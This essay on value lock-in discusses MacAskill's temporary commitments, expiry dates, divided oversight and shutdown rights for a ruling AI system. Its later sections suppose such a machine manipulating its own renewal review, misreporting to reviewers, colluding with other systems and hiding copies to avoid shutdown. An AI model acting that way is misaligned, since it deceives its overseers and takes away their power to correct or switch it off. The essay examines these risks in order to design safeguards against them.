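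Survival has a special claim to permanence because extinction ends every other choice. A generation that survives can correct its parents' mistakes about freedom or justice, so a lasting commitment to survival seems to keep open more options than it closes. Permanent arrangements could also help two rival states avoid a war, because they could build AI systems to enforce a treaty that neither could break later.

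People have tried to make terrible values permanent. The US constitution placed very few rules beyond amendment, and one of them protected the slave trade, which Congress could not ban before 1808. In 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have prevented any later amendment from letting it abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified it, and Americans abolished slavery in 1865. Anyone who chooses permanent values today may well be making an equally serious mistake without realising it.

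People also learn about values by seeing others live by different ones. After New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, sceptics elsewhere could see that none of the predicted disasters followed. A world with one permanent set of values would have no such examples to learn from. MacAskill worries that moral progress could also suffer once people can design the next generation's values, because it may depend on new generations forming their own views.

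Even a narrow ban needs somebody to interpret it. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution abolished slavery except as punishment for a crime, and Southern states later used this exception to lease convicts, most of them Black, to plantations and mines. "Survival" is far more open to interpretation. It could mean the survival of the species, a habitable planet or humanity's long-term potential, and somebody would have to decide whether a digital copy of a human mind counted as human. If a stored AI system made these decisions, whoever trained it would have great influence over later generations.

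The case for permanence is therefore much stronger for a few prohibitions than for an objective. A ban on slavery leaves people free to decide most other things, while an objective ranks every policy. The argument from keeping options open supports a permanent ban on weapons that could cause extinction, but not a permanent ruler, because people living under one would have no power to choose among those options.

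### MacAskill's temporary commitments

William MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-term future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. He has continued to argue in 2026 that nobody knows enough to aim at one fixed vision of the best future.

His main practical advice is to keep options open. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he proposes that major new laws and institutions should end unless people renew them, and that governments should delay decisions they don't yet understand, such as who may own resources in space.

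MacAskill uses *viatopia* to mean a society on track for a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) applies the idea of escape velocity to reflection. The country that leads in AI might pause its most advanced work for a month, then decide whether to pause for another. A global convention might take a month to write a constitution that lasted only a year. People who would never agree to a pause of several decades might agree to one of these short steps, and by the end they would know more about whether to take the next.

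A reader, Jacob Watts, replied that a series of longer and longer constitutions could also describe a world sliding into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. The economist Robin Hanson had raised a broader difficulty with MacAskill's earlier work. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he wrote that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and to limit competition between values. Such a power might be very hard to remove once the pause was over. MacAskill would presumably divide it among several countries, but they would still have to give it up when the pause ended.

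### Safeguards when the machine runs the review

Expiry dates for laws and agreements have a long history. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under temporary agreements, and this helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Talks on a lasting agreement started five years later, and the agreement took effect four years after that.

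An expiry date is stronger than a right of repeal because the machine's authority ends if people do nothing. But legislators often renew what they meant to be temporary. The US Congress set many surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire after four years, then made most of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing others until 2020. A ruling machine could make renewal almost automatic by forecasting that famine would follow if its authority ended. If it ran the water and power supplies, the forecast might be correct. An expiry date would still work if the machine needed a new digital key to continue, only people could issue the key, and they had another way to supply water and power.

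MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, a review scheduled after 20 years would follow as much progress as would otherwise take 200. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation rather than a set number of years.

Reviewers would have even more trouble with the evidence. If no catastrophe had happened, the machine could report that it had prevented one, and if one had, it could recommend that it be given more power. Reviewers would need their own measurements, their own forecasting models and, for comparison, some regions that had lived under different rules. The machine's survival objective would favour treating those regions as a danger. The review would have almost no value if the machine wrote it and its advice had shaped the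 voters' opinions.

Dividing authority among several systems is a better safeguard, because a second system with its own data can expose a false report. MacAskill recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and have more than one branch of government oversee it. But the systems must be different from one another. Suppose three of them have to approve any change to the voting rules, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful one. All three will approve it one time in 1,000 if they make mistakes independently, but one time in ten if they are copies of the same model. Different systems might also collude, or the strongest might take over the rest. Divided authority would also be slower, which is a serious problem if its job is to stop one person with a terrible weapon.

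A legal right to switch the machine off is of little use unless people can physically do it. The design in *AGI and Lock-in* makes this very difficult, because the copies that protect the goal from an earthquake would also protect it from a parliament that wanted to remove it. The machine would also have a reason to hide some copies if it predicted that humanity's chances of survival would fall without it. People would need to know where every copy was, control the hardware, and build the machine to accept correction, which researchers call *corrigibility*.

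The countries would also have to decide who could turn the machine off. If any one of five countries could do so, a hostile government could turn it off just before an attack. If all five had to agree, the machine could stay on forever by persuading just one of them to refuse. Requiring three of the five to agree would reduce both dangers. The countries would need to practise turning it off as well. Hospitals test their backup generators before the power fails, and a society that relied on a machine could similarly switch it off for a week each year to check that people could still set the water cap themselves.
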